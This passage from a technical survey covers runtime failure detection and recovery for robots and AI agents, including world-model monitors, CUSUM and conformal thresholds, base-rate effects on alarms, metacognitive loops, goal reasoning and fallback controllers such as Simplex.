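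*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares compressed image features instead. A vision network extracts features from each image, and another network compresses them to 2,048 numbers. The world model receives four consecutive sets of these numbers and the next four commanded actions. From successful demonstrations, it learns to turn random noise into the features that should follow. The monitor runs this process backwards from the observed features. Features typical of a successful run should lead back to a point near the centre of the noise distribution, while unusual ones should end up further away. The mismatch score is the squared distance from the centre.

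Huang and colleagues distinguish their score, which tests the outcome, from the world model's uncertainty, which describes the forecast. The score also differs from a check for odd-looking single images, which could miss a frozen camera, one of their test failures, because each image may look normal even though it should have changed after the robot moved. In tests on four surgery-like tasks, two simulated and two on a real robot, the wrist-camera monitor detected 95.6% of failures, with an average delay of 0.98 seconds, and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Averaged over four training runs, the detection rate was 93.4% and the false alarm rate was 4.7%.

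Compression removes detail, so the monitor will miss any failure visible only in that detail. It also examines only eight time steps at once, which is less than a second on the real robot. A robot that smoothly performs the wrong step could produce normal-looking changes throughout. Immediate expectations leave a similar gap because they also cover only what has just happened and what comes next.

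In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show why a longer history matters. An object resting on a table is normal before a grasp, a sign of failure after a command to lift it, and correct again after the robot puts it down. The image may be identical in all three cases. Their monitor feeds a world model's predictions into a network that processes the whole sequence so far. In tests on real robots, a version that evaluated each time step separately scored 0.50 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The full version scored 0.87 or more in three of four settings.

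On simulated household tasks that averaged 8,557 steps, Foresight reached a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best rival method. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs detected and the share of successful runs correctly passed.) Zhang and colleagues chose the alarm setting that gave each method its best score, so performance in use could be lower. Foresight learns from labelled successes and failures which predicted futures tend to end badly, rather than measuring the difference between a prediction and an observation. It may therefore miss a new kind of failure that Huang and colleagues' method, trained only on successes, could detect.

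A monitor can also track task progress by learning how far successful runs have usually advanced by a given time and raising an alarm when the robot falls behind. *RAFAIL* (2026) uses a related approach that focuses on relationships, such as the one between a gripper and an object or between an object and its target. A vision-language model labels successful demonstrations with task progress and the importance of each relationship, but the monitor does not need that model while the robot is working. On three real tasks, *RAFAIL* reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative tested. Ignoring everything outside these relationships should reduce alarms about irrelevant changes, but the monitor may miss a failure such as the robot knocking over a glass while moving its target object correctly.

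A monitor could also compare predicted and actual reward, the number that scores how well a task is going. In many robot tasks, the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and it arrives only at the end, too late for the monitor to help. A more frequent reward would allow earlier comparisons, but the monitor would still miss any damage that does not affect the reward.

All these methods depend on accurate predictions. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests world models as substitutes for running a policy in a simulator or on a robot. In one example, the policy failed while placing an object, but the world model predicted a failure while carrying it. A monitor using that model could raise a false alarm during the carry and then miss the real failure.

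### EMPIRIC: learned physics with explicit predicates

EMPIRIC (Liang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) is a robot agent that combines a learned world model with expectations that people can read. It starts with a physics engine that can predict how rigid objects move and collide. A language model writes code for whatever the engine lacks, such as glue, wind or boiling water. In one task, the agent has to build a bridge from glued blocks. Its code can count how long two blocks have been touching and join them once the glue has had time to cure. The agent estimates the curing time from experiments.

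The agent also writes predicates, which are short programs that return true or false, such as Attached(a, b) for two blocks. It annotates each skill in its plan with the predicates that should hold afterwards. Monitoring then works as follows:

1. The robot performs the skill and records the new observations.
2. The agent draws 16 samples from its current belief. Each combines possible values for unknowns such as curing time with a possible state of the world.
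3. It evaluates the expected predicate in every sample.
4. If the predicate is true in fewer than half of them, which means seven or fewer, it counts as unmet. The plan stops by default.
5. The agent can then change its plan, collect more data, update its estimates or rewrite its code.

If the agent lifts one of two blocks it believes are glued together and the other stays behind, Attached(a, b) fails and the agent has evidence against its model of the glue. The samples average the readings taken since each object last moved, so one noisy reading is unlikely to change the result. Predicates also tolerate harmless errors. A strict comparison of positions would have raised an alarm in one experiment, where the world model mispredicted the position of a lifted beam but remained useful for choosing where to place the blocks.

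In the 2019 taxonomy, these predicates work mainly as immediate expectations. An EMPIRIC robot that lit beacon 1 and drove away would not detect that the beacon had gone out unless the agent had also attached "beacon 1 lit" to a later skill. The agent is not required to do this, since it can leave skills unannotated, and it can even switch off the rule that stops the plan.

The 16 samples also share the same code, so they represent uncertainty about the curing time but not about whether the code describes glue correctly. If the code models a hidden quantity incorrectly, all 16 samples can give the same wrong answer for a predicate that depends on it. Liang and colleagues state that the belief is not calibrated by construction, so a predicate true in 80% of samples need not be true 80% of the time. They did not test how closely these frequencies match.

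EMPIRIC solved all 25 runs across five simulated tasks, while the three baseline agents solved 14 to 16. The experiments did not include a version without monitoring, so they do not show how much the predicates contributed. The total fell to 20 without the supplied tools for estimating unknown values, and to 21 without the support for handling uncertainty. In the balloon task, these two versions failed five times between them, each time because balloons burst on the ceiling, which the robot could not undo. The rule of fewer than half treats a missed failure and a false alarm as equally serious, which is a poor assumption when one mistake can end the task.

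## When is a mismatch large enough to count?

A prediction rarely matches an observation exactly, even when nothing is wrong, because sensors are noisy, wheels slip and models leave things out. A monitor therefore needs a rule for deciding when a mismatch is large enough, or has lasted long enough, to justify an alarm. Most of the theory comes from aerospace engineering and factory quality control, and is older than the learned robot policies researchers now apply it to.

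### Residuals

Engineers call the difference between what a system does and what a model predicts a residual:

residual = observed value − predicted value

*Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) describes the standard design. A filter, a program that estimates a system's state from noisy measurements, predicts the next measurement on the assumption that nothing has changed. The residual should stay small while that assumption holds. The idea was already established by then. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) covers statistical tests on "innovations", another name for a filter's residuals.

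A residual requires two sources of information about the same quantity. *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* (Lou, Willsky and Verghese, 1983) states that every failure detection method relies on such redundancy. The second source can be another sensor or a mathematical model, and engineers call the use of a model analytical redundancy. In a simple example from *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026), a healthy system with input u and output y obeys dy/dt + y = u, so r = dy/dt + y − u is a residual because it equals zero until something breaks.

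Ideally, a residual would respond only to faults, not to disturbances such as noise, wind and rough ground. Real models can't separate the two completely, so making a filter more sensitive to faults usually makes it more sensitive to harmless disturbances too.

The size of a residual means little until the monitor compares it with normal variation. Suppose a vehicle's software expects it to advance 100 cm per time step, and the measured distance normally varies with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the fence stops the vehicle, the residual is −100 cm, or 20 standard deviations, and almost any rule would detect it. A motor fault that makes the vehicle travel 105 cm per step is harder to detect because the average residual is only one standard deviation, and many normal steps have larger residuals.

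### A single threshold

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a fixed limit. Factories have long used this rule in Shewhart charts. The table shows how the limit affects a monitor whose residuals are independent and normally distributed. All times are averages, in steps.

| Limit, in standard deviations | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a shift of 1 | Time to detect a shift of 3 |
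|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 15,787 | 741 | 6.3 |

Raising the limit from 3 to 4 makes false alarms about 43 times rarer, but the monitor takes 17 times as long to detect the faulty motor. A fault may also end before the monitor detects it. With a limit of 3, a one-standard-deviation fault that lasts ten steps has about a 79% chance of causing no alarm.

### CUSUM

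A single threshold is applied to each residual without regard to earlier ones. Ten residuals in a row that are all slightly too high are strong evidence of a fault, even if none of them crosses the threshold. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up these small deviations.

For each observation x, the monitor calculates how much more probable x would be after the change than before it, and takes the logarithm of that ratio. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain why this works: the logarithm is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. The monitor updates a running total W:

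W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + log-likelihood ratio of x(n))

The monitor raises an alarm when the running total W reaches a threshold h. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 and their mean shifts by δ, the log-likelihood ratio for a residual x is δx − δ²/2. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, the monitor therefore subtracts 0.5 from each residual and adds the result to W.

Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long normal run from delaying fault detection. Without the reset, the total would drift down to about −500 after 1,000 normal steps, and after a fault began, it would take roughly 1,000 more steps to return to zero.

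*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, works through 15 simulated measurements. The first seven have a mean of 50 and the rest a mean of about 56.5, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations. No measurement crosses a three-standard-deviation limit. CUSUM with h = 5 raises an alarm at measurement 12, the fifth after the change:

| Measurement | Residual, in standard deviations | Residual − 0.5 | Running total |
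|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 8 (first after the change) | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 5.91: alarm |

The chapter also compares average times to an alarm for the two methods. Its CUSUM keeps a second total for downward shifts.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Single threshold at 3 | CUSUM with h = 5 |
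|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects the smaller shifts much sooner and raises fewer false alarms. The single threshold is slightly faster for a shift of 3 because one large residual is enough to trigger it, so engineers often run both.

### The limit on speed

However good the method, a monitor needs time to gather evidence. Xie and colleagues present a bound that the statisticians Lorden and Lai proved. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

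delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between changed and normal behaviour, which is the average evidence each observation supplies after the change. CUSUM approaches this limit as false alarms become rarer. If changed behaviour produces the same residuals as normal behaviour, D is zero and the monitor cannot detect the change, however long it runs.

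For normally distributed residuals with a standard deviation of 1, D = δ²/2. If the designer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the numerator is ln(10,000) = 9.21.

- For a shift of one standard deviation, D = 0.5 and the delay is about 18 steps.
- For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, D = 0.03125 and the delay is about 295 steps.

The vehicle could therefore detect an error of 5 cm per step in about 18 steps, but an error a quarter of that size, 1.25 cm, would take about 295 steps, or 16 times as long. Allowing only one false alarm per million steps, a hundredfold reduction, has a much smaller effect, increasing the delay for the 5 cm error from 18 steps to about 28.

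The formula is approximate. For the textbook's CUSUM, which averages one false alarm every 465 steps, it predicts a delay of 12.3 steps for a shift of one standard deviation, but the calculated delay is 10.4. Designers who want firm limits can use *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), which shows that a CUSUM threshold of h gives a mean time to false alarm of at least e^h. A threshold of 9.21 therefore guarantees a mean of at least 10,000 steps. If the designer has tuned CUSUM to the shift that occurs, the paper's upper bound on the average delay at that threshold is about 23 steps for the larger shift and 334 for the smaller one.

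These calculations assume independent residuals and known distributions before and after the change. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, shows how much harder detection can be without them. The detectors try to identify when a language model starts making things up, using 33 measurements per token (a word or part of a word). Itkin estimates D at 3.5, which gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens with one false alarm per 100 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens for the hallucinations they caught, but every detector caught fewer than a third. The delay was 56 to 66 tokens when misses were included.

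Itkin attributes most of the gap to the learned score, which captured only about 22% of the estimated divergence. But that estimate assumes the measurements are normally distributed and unrelated, which Itkin calls the wrong model for the data. A CUSUM built on the same assumption took 41 tokens. The true minimum may therefore be well above 1.3.

One false alarm per 100 tokens would also affect most texts. A typical text in the test had about 120 tokens, so if errors were independent, about 70% of texts without a hallucination would trigger at least one alarm. Limiting false alarms to 1% of such texts would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens. Robot designers, too, often need to know whether a false alarm will interrupt a run. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves that if a designer limits the chance of any false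 alarm in T steps to p, the minimum detection delay grows with ln(T) + ln(1/p).

### Conformal prediction

The mismatch scores of a neural-network monitor seldom follow a known distribution. Conformal prediction avoids the problem by setting the threshold directly from past successful runs:

1. Collect n successful runs that played no part in building the monitor.
2. Record the highest mismatch score in each run.
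3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate α.
4. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest, and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 19 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. Suppose the robot completes another successful run under the same conditions. Each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new run exceeds the threshold is 1 in 20. This holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states the resulting guarantee that the probability of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run is at most α.

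A small calibration set limits how low a false-alarm rate the method can guarantee. With ten runs, the lowest is 1 in 11, or about 9%. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) had ten successful runs for each of its two real-robot tasks and averaged its results over ten target rates from 1% to 10%. Ten runs are too few to guarantee nine of those targets.

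The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets a designer might have collected. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that many individual detectors missed their target even though the average met it. In the example with 19 runs, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9 to the power 19) that all 19 scores are so low that the monitor's actual false alarm rate is above 10%, and the designer would not know. The 2022 paper proposes a different method, based on PAC-Bayes theory, that lets designers make the share of detectors that miss their target as small as they like.

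### Thresholds that change during a run

In a normal run, the mismatch score may be low while a robot is approaching an object and high while it is grasping it. A constant threshold high enough to avoid false alarms during the grasp may miss a problem during the approach. Many monitors for learned robot policies, including those in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and *SAFE* (2025), therefore use a conformal band, a threshold that varies over the run.

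Zhang and colleagues use successful calibration runs to set the threshold for their Foresight monitor. At each time t, they calculate the runs' mean score μ(t) and a measure σ(t) of how widely the scores spread. For each run, they find the largest value that (score − μ(t)) / σ(t) reaches. They then choose q so that only a share α of these largest values exceed it, and set the threshold at time t to μ(t) + q × σ(t).

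Suppose q = 3 and normal scores average 2 with a spread of 0.5 during the approach, and 6 with a spread of 2 during the grasp. The thresholds are then 3.5 and 12, so a score of 5 raises an alarm during the approach but not during the grasp. Taking each run's largest deviation makes the guarantee apply to the whole run. Strictly, μ(t) and σ(t) should come from different runs than q, and *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses two calibration sets for this reason.

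Römer and colleagues compared this kind of band with a simpler threshold, set separately at each time step, that has no guarantee for the whole run. The band detected 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. The simpler threshold detected 91% of failures, and detected them earlier, but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. The band's false alarm rate was still above the highest target of 10%. One likely reason is that the test runs included changed objects and starting positions, while the guarantee covers only runs like those used for calibration.

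### No promise about failures

Conformal prediction limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures. With α = 5%, a monitor that ignored the robot and assigned each run a random score would satisfy the guarantee, yet it would catch only 5% of failures. Römer and colleagues note that their own method's guarantee applies only to recognising successes, and that a similar guarantee for failures would require examples of failure. These are often dangerous to collect, and they may not resemble the next failure.

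*SAFE* states that when a score leaves the band, the monitor can declare a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α. With α = 5%, this means that at most 5% of successful runs would trigger an alarm. The chance that an alarm is right may not be 95%, because it also depends on what share of failures the monitor catches and how common failures are.

The band also does not determine when the alarm comes. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) show one failed run in which *SAFE* raised the alarm before anything had gone wrong and another in which it raised the alarm late. They attribute this to the training labels, which mark every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the normal part at the beginning.

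### Calibration when conditions change

A monitor matters most when conditions change, but its calibration is also least reliable then. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the environment, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift among the reasons conformal guarantees don't strictly hold in use. It also warns that measurements close together in time are correlated. Using a single score per run avoids this problem within a run, but separate runs can still be correlated. If a gripper is slowly wearing out, for example, tomorrow's run will resemble today's more than last month's.

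One response is to calibrate on a wider range of conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) extend *SAFE*, which monitors vision-language-action models (neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements). They run the robot again with distracting objects in the scene and reworded instructions, then use the new and original runs to train the monitor, set its band or both.

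Their main measure, F1, combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the altered runs for calibration alone raised F1 by 0.04 or less in all four settings, two simulated and two real, though it improved a second measure, of how well the monitor separated failures from successes, by more. Using them for both training and calibration raised F1 by between 0.01 and 0.13. The largest gain was on a real robot, from 0.41 to 0.54, but a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73 there. In the other three settings, using the altered runs for both did better than always predicting failure.

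Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and that performance may still fall under changes their altered runs don't cover. Wider calibration can also make the monitor miss more failures. If successful runs in cluttered scenes have higher scores, including them raises the threshold, and failures in tidy scenes that the monitor would have caught before may now fall below it.

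### How often is an alarm right?

A monitor might catch 90% of failures and raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs. Its usefulness would depend heavily on how often the robot fails.

| | One run in five fails | One run in 1,000 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Total runs | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Failed runs | 200 | 100 |
| Correct alarms (90% of failures) | 180 | 90 |
| False alarms (5% of successes) | 40 | 4,995 |
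| Share of alarms that are right | 82% | 1.8% |

The monitor's balanced accuracy is 92.5% in both columns. But when failures are rare, more than 98% of its alarms are false, because there are so many more successful runs than failed ones. An operator who receives 55 false alarms for each correct one will probably start to ignore all of them.

Research tests usually resemble the first column. Ma and colleagues tested three robot policies, which failed in 19% to 46% of runs. A robot reliable enough for everyday use should fail far less often, so the same monitor would look much worse on it, and would get worse each time engineers improved the policy.

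If one run in 1,000 fails and the monitor catches 90% of failures, at least half of its alarms will be correct only if it raises false alarms in no more than 0.09% of successful runs. Guaranteeing that rate with conformal prediction would take more than 1,100 successful calibration runs.

### When monitoring pays

A low share of correct alarms can still be acceptable if a false alarm does little harm and a failure does a lot. Under the 2006 rule from Anderson and colleagues, D × V > F × I, true detections (D) times their average value (V) must exceed false alarms (F) times their average harm (I). They measure V as the total performance that a response saves over the time the agent would otherwise have taken to recover, and I as the performance that an unnecessary response loses.

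In the table's first column, monitoring is worthwhile if the benefit of a correct alarm is more than 0.22 times the harm of a false one. In the second column, the benefit must be more than 55.5 times the harm, so if a false alarm wastes one minute of an operator's time, a correct alarm must save more than 55.5 minutes. Preventing a robot from damaging itself could easily meet that standard, but preventing it from dropping a sponge would not.

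The rule can also help a designer choose between thresholds. If 200 of 1,000 runs fail, the detection rates that Römer and colleagues report imply 144 correct and 128 false alarms for the band, and 182 correct and 280 false alarms for the simpler threshold. The simpler threshold adds 38 correct alarms and 152 false ones, so it is better if the benefit of a correct alarm is more than four times the harm of a false one. It also warns earlier, which could justify it at a lower ratio because V falls as the delay grows.

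Anderson and colleagues also propose a fuller formula that includes computing resources. It multiplies total performance by Q/R, where R is the resources used and Q is the value of performance relative to resources. But Q is the same for an agent with a monitor and one without, so it cannot affect which scores higher, although Anderson and colleagues assume in their example that it does. Subtracting a term for the computing resources used from D × V − F × I avoids the problem.

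In the learning agents that Anderson and colleagues studied, discarding everything learned and starting again was more disruptive than temporarily exploring a little more. An agent that tries extra exploration first can therefore use a more sensitive monitor, because false alarms do less harm.

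## What does the agent do once an expectation has failed?

Detecting a failed expectation is useful only if the agent then responds well, and the failure rarely shows what the agent should do. Some researchers give the agent general strategies for diagnosing a problem and choosing a remedy. Others prepare a safe fallback in advance and design the system so that the fallback is always reachable. With both approaches, correcting an error is often harder than detecting it.

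### The metacognitive loop

An agent with a metacognitive loop notes an anomaly, assesses it, guides a response into place, and then checks whether the response has worked. *The Metacognitive Loop*, by Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, describes the 2010 version, a software module that designers attach to an existing system, called the host. The host gives the module its expectations, its sensor readings and a list of corrections it can carry out. *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* (Cox, Oates and Perlis, 2011) gives an example of an expectation. When an agent is commanded to go to a location, it expects to be there within ten seconds.

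The module contains three linked Bayesian networks, which are graphs that record how the probability of one thing depends on others:

- The indications network covers symptoms, such as a missing reward or a position that did not change as expected.
- The failures network covers possible causes, such as a broken sensor or an error in the agent's model of the world.
- The responses network covers remedies, from general ones such as rebuilding a model to specific commands that the host can execute.

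When an expectation fails, the module marks the symptoms it has observed and calculates how probable each cause is. From this it calculates how likely each response is to repair the problem, then picks the response with the highest expected utility, taking cost into account. If the problem persists, it records that the response did not work, recalculates and chooses again. Only the outer edges of the indications and responses networks are specific to the host, so the same module can in principle serve a robot or a dialogue program.

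Earlier versions went straight from symptoms to responses. In *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition*, Anderson, Schmill and colleagues explain that they added the failures network because symptoms are ambiguous. One symptom can have several causes, and some causes become plausible only when several symptoms appear together. In their example, a learning agent moves to a square where it expects a reward and receives nothing. The reward may have moved, or the agent's reward sensor may be broken. The agent needs to relearn in the first case, but in the second, relearning could destroy a good policy.

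### The vehicle at the fence

The driverless vehicle that kept driving into a fence shows how the stages fit together.

**Note.** The vehicle expects its position to advance while its wheels turn. After a few seconds the wheels are still turning but the position has not changed. The module marks two symptoms: an action has had no effect, and the problem concerns location.

**Assess.** Possible causes of the failure include an obstacle that the vehicle cannot detect, wheels slipping on loose ground, and a position sensor that has frozen while the vehicle moves normally. Suppose the module assigns these causes probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

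Suppose solving the problem is worth 1, and each response has the cost and chance of success given below. The expected utility of a response is its overall chance of success minus its cost.

| Response | Works if blocked | Works if slipping | Works if sensor frozen | Cost | Utility at first | Utility after reversing fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse and steer another way | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.48 | Ruled out |
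| Call for help | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Restart the position sensor | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Apply more throttle | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.07 | −0.04 |

The vehicle reverses first. If that does not help, the probability of an obstacle falls from 0.60 to 0.29 and that of a frozen sensor rises from 0.15 to 0.36, so the module restarts the sensor next. A module that ranked its responses only once, from the symptoms alone, would call for help at that point, which costs much more.

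### Is a short list of responses enough?

Haidarian and colleagues argue that a small set of general-purpose responses covers nearly all possible problems, so an agent does not need a separate remedy for each one. Their list includes trying again, ignoring the problem, making small random changes, confirming data, checking equipment, asking for help, starting training, giving up and shutting down. They suggest that even small random movements would have been better for the vehicle at the fence than staying stuck.

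Their dialogue program can try such responses in sequence. If a user does not answer a question in the expected time, the program repeats the question. If the user still does not answer, it asks whether everything is OK, and after that it may stop expecting an answer. The same approach helped with a train-control program. When a user said "Send the Boston train to New York" and then "No, send the Boston train to New York", the original program sent the same train again. The version with the loop treated the repeated order as evidence that it had chosen the wrong train, and sent a different one.

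In a harder case, Anderson and colleagues gave a simulated tank in a game a plan for capturing gun emplacements by driving over them. The plan failed when the emplacements had armour, because the tank could not drive over them and they destroyed it. The module compared the plan's successes with its failures and identified armour as the difference. It then tried actions whose effect on armour it did not know, until it discovered that shooting reduced the armour. Trial and error was practical here because the game replaces each destroyed tank.

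The claim that a short list of responses covers nearly every anomaly is hard to refute, because an agent can respond to any problem by asking for help or giving up. A harder test is whether the responses restore performance, which depends largely on the specific actions behind each general heading. On the Cassini spacecraft, "check equipment" meant a timed sequence of radio swaps that engineers had worked out in advance. The satellite that turned its dish away from Earth could not have asked for help, and small random turns might never have pointed the dish back. Some general responses are also dangerous in certain settings, such as random movements near people or, as several road incidents show, stopping in traffic.

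Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the links between their networks were still very sparse. They had not decided how to set the strengths of the links, or whether each new host would need its own. The list is therefore better seen as a way to organise a designer's work than as a substitute for it.

### Changing the goal

Most of the loop's responses try to get the host back to its existing task, but sometimes the agent should be doing something else. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, divides goal-driven autonomy, the design that lets agents adopt new goals, into four steps. Suppose an agent is building towers from blocks, and one of the blocks catches fire:

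1. **Detect a discrepancy.** The agent expected the top of the block to be clear for the next one, and it is not.
2. **Explain it.** The block is on fire, and an arsonist may have lit it.
3. **Formulate a goal.** The agent should catch the arsonist.
4. **Manage its goals.** The agent decides whether to pursue the new goal now or finish the tower first.

Aha's later, fuller model, the goal lifecycle, gives the agent more options in the last step. The agent can continue with its plan, repair it, make a new one, defer the goal or drop it. Aha argues that such agents are most useful where designers cannot specify the right goal for every situation and people are not always available to choose one. Underwater vehicles, for example, may be out of contact for weeks.

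The explanation step can be simple or elaborate. Cox and colleagues contrast the metacognitive loop, whose networks need little knowledge, with Meta-AQUA, which relies on detailed patterns of faulty reasoning. The loop can suggest that a model is wrong, while Meta-AQUA can identify which piece of knowledge was wrong. But Meta-AQUA cannot act in a world, and the loop has only a weak model of perception and no model of memory. Cox and colleagues proposed combining the two lines of work in a new architecture, which became MIDCA, the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture.

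MIDCA runs one cycle of perceiving, interpreting, planning and acting on the world, and a second, similar cycle on its own reasoning. It has two ways of generating goals, and the example of the burning block comes from a test that compared them. The statistical method takes less work. MIDCA learns a decision tree from examples of situations that do and do not call for a particular goal, and uses it to respond to a fire with the goal of putting it out. The other method uses Meta-AQUA-style explanations, which experts have to write for each domain, and leads to the goal of catching the arsonist.

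As fires became more frequent, the score of the statistical version fell towards that of an agent that ignored fires. The version that used explanations stayed close to perfect because it removed the cause. The test conditions favoured it, since an arsonist was setting the fires and its library already contained that explanation. If the blocks had been overheating, it would have wasted time looking for an arsonist.

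MIDCA's second cycle applies the same idea to MIDCA's own reasoning. If the planner returns no plan, this violates the expectation that it will produce one, and MIDCA replaces the planner. The 2016 version went directly from this symptom to the goal of replacing the planner without diagnosing the cause, a shortcut that the designers of the metacognitive loop had already abandoned.

### When an anomaly is not a problem

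An agent that responds to every anomaly may never finish its task. It could simply ignore anomalies as long as its score keeps rising, but this works only if the score reflects any harm in time for the agent to respond. A later version of MIDCA instead tries to explain why an anomaly would matter.

Its test case was a simulated underwater vehicle with orders to clear mines from two areas of a shipping lane. Mines anywhere else are unexpected, but only those in the lane threaten ships. When the vehicle finds an unexpected mine, it searches its library of explanation patterns for one that fits. If the mine is in the lane, one pattern links it to a future explosion involving a friendly ship, so the vehicle treats the mine as a problem and adopts the goal of clearing the lane. If the mine is outside the lane, the pattern does not fit and the vehicle moves on.

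With 80 seconds available, this vehicle scored 17 points, compared with 11 for one that cleared every mine it met and 10 for one that ignored all unexpected mines. The scoring favoured the selective vehicle because mines outside the lane earned nothing and took time to clear. A serious weakness of the method is that the agent treats any anomaly it cannot explain as harmless, so it would ignore a new kind of danger for which nobody had written a pattern.

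Language models offer a way to judge anomalies that nobody anticipated. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with written descriptions of unusual scenes around a flying taxi. Some were dangerous, such as a fighter jet nearby, and others were harmless, such as a plane on a known flight path. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering without that reasoning, called for one in 97% of the dangerous cases and 54% of the harmless ones.

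Language models have improved greatly since then, and researchers now also use them to write safety rules that a separate program enforces. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* that such rules protect a robot only if they cover the hazard. For example, the rules may have to cover the use of a hammer as a weapon.

### Fallbacks that the agent can reach in time

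Dong and colleagues note that a robot's monitor can fail in three separate ways: its condition may miss the failure, it may detect the failure late, or no recovery may be possible by then. A fallback can therefore work only if

detection delay + decision time + time to carry out the fallback ≤ time left before harm

Engineers can shorten the terms on the left, or make the system behave more cautiously so that the time on the right stays long enough.

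In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified one is ready to take over. The simple controller can recover only from certain states, and engineers calculate this recoverable region in advance. A decision module has to switch controllers while the system is still inside the region, early enough to allow for any movement before the next check. For example, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle could travel another metre before braking, so the module must switch at least 11 metres from an obstacle. The module needs the positions of both the vehicle and the obstacle to do this, so Simplex would not have helped at the fence unless another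 sensor had detected it.

**Fallback-safe predictive control.** *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses perception failures. It describes a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway, guided by a neural network trained on images taken on clear mornings. When it started to rain, the network's position estimates immediately became unreliable, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

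Their controller avoids depending on those estimates in an emergency. At every step it plans a short way ahead for the normal task and also plans a fallback that uses only simpler measurements. The fallback must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the system can stay safe without the failed perception. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a state because it no longer needs to see obstacles. If a normal action would make the recovery set unreachable, the controller changes the action.

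The fallback works in time only if a recovery set is reachable at the start, the simpler measurements remain accurate, and the monitor detects perception errors above a chosen limit. Raising this limit makes the controller more cautious in normal use, but lowering it triggers the fallback more often. Sinha and his co-authors calibrate the monitor using conformal prediction on trial runs that include the new conditions. Given examples of failure, the method can limit missed failures as well as false alarms, but the guarantee holds only in conditions like those in the trials.

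In a 2024 paper, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues add a language model that chooses among several fallbacks. Their system, AESOP, converts each of a drone's camera observations into a text description and then into a list of numbers, which it compares with past normal observations. This takes about a twentieth of a second on the drone's onboard computer. If the observation is unusual, the language model, which is slower, decides whether the drone should carry on, land somewhere else or hover.

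While the drone waits for the language model to choose a fallback, it has to keep the fallbacks within reach. AESOP therefore plans a path to each one and makes all the paths identical for the longest time the language model might take. The drone follows this shared section during the wait, which usually slows it down. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen fallback within the planning period if at least one was reachable at the start, the language model answers within the time limit and the drone moves as its motion model predicts. They do not prove that the language model will choose the right fallback or that more than one will be available.

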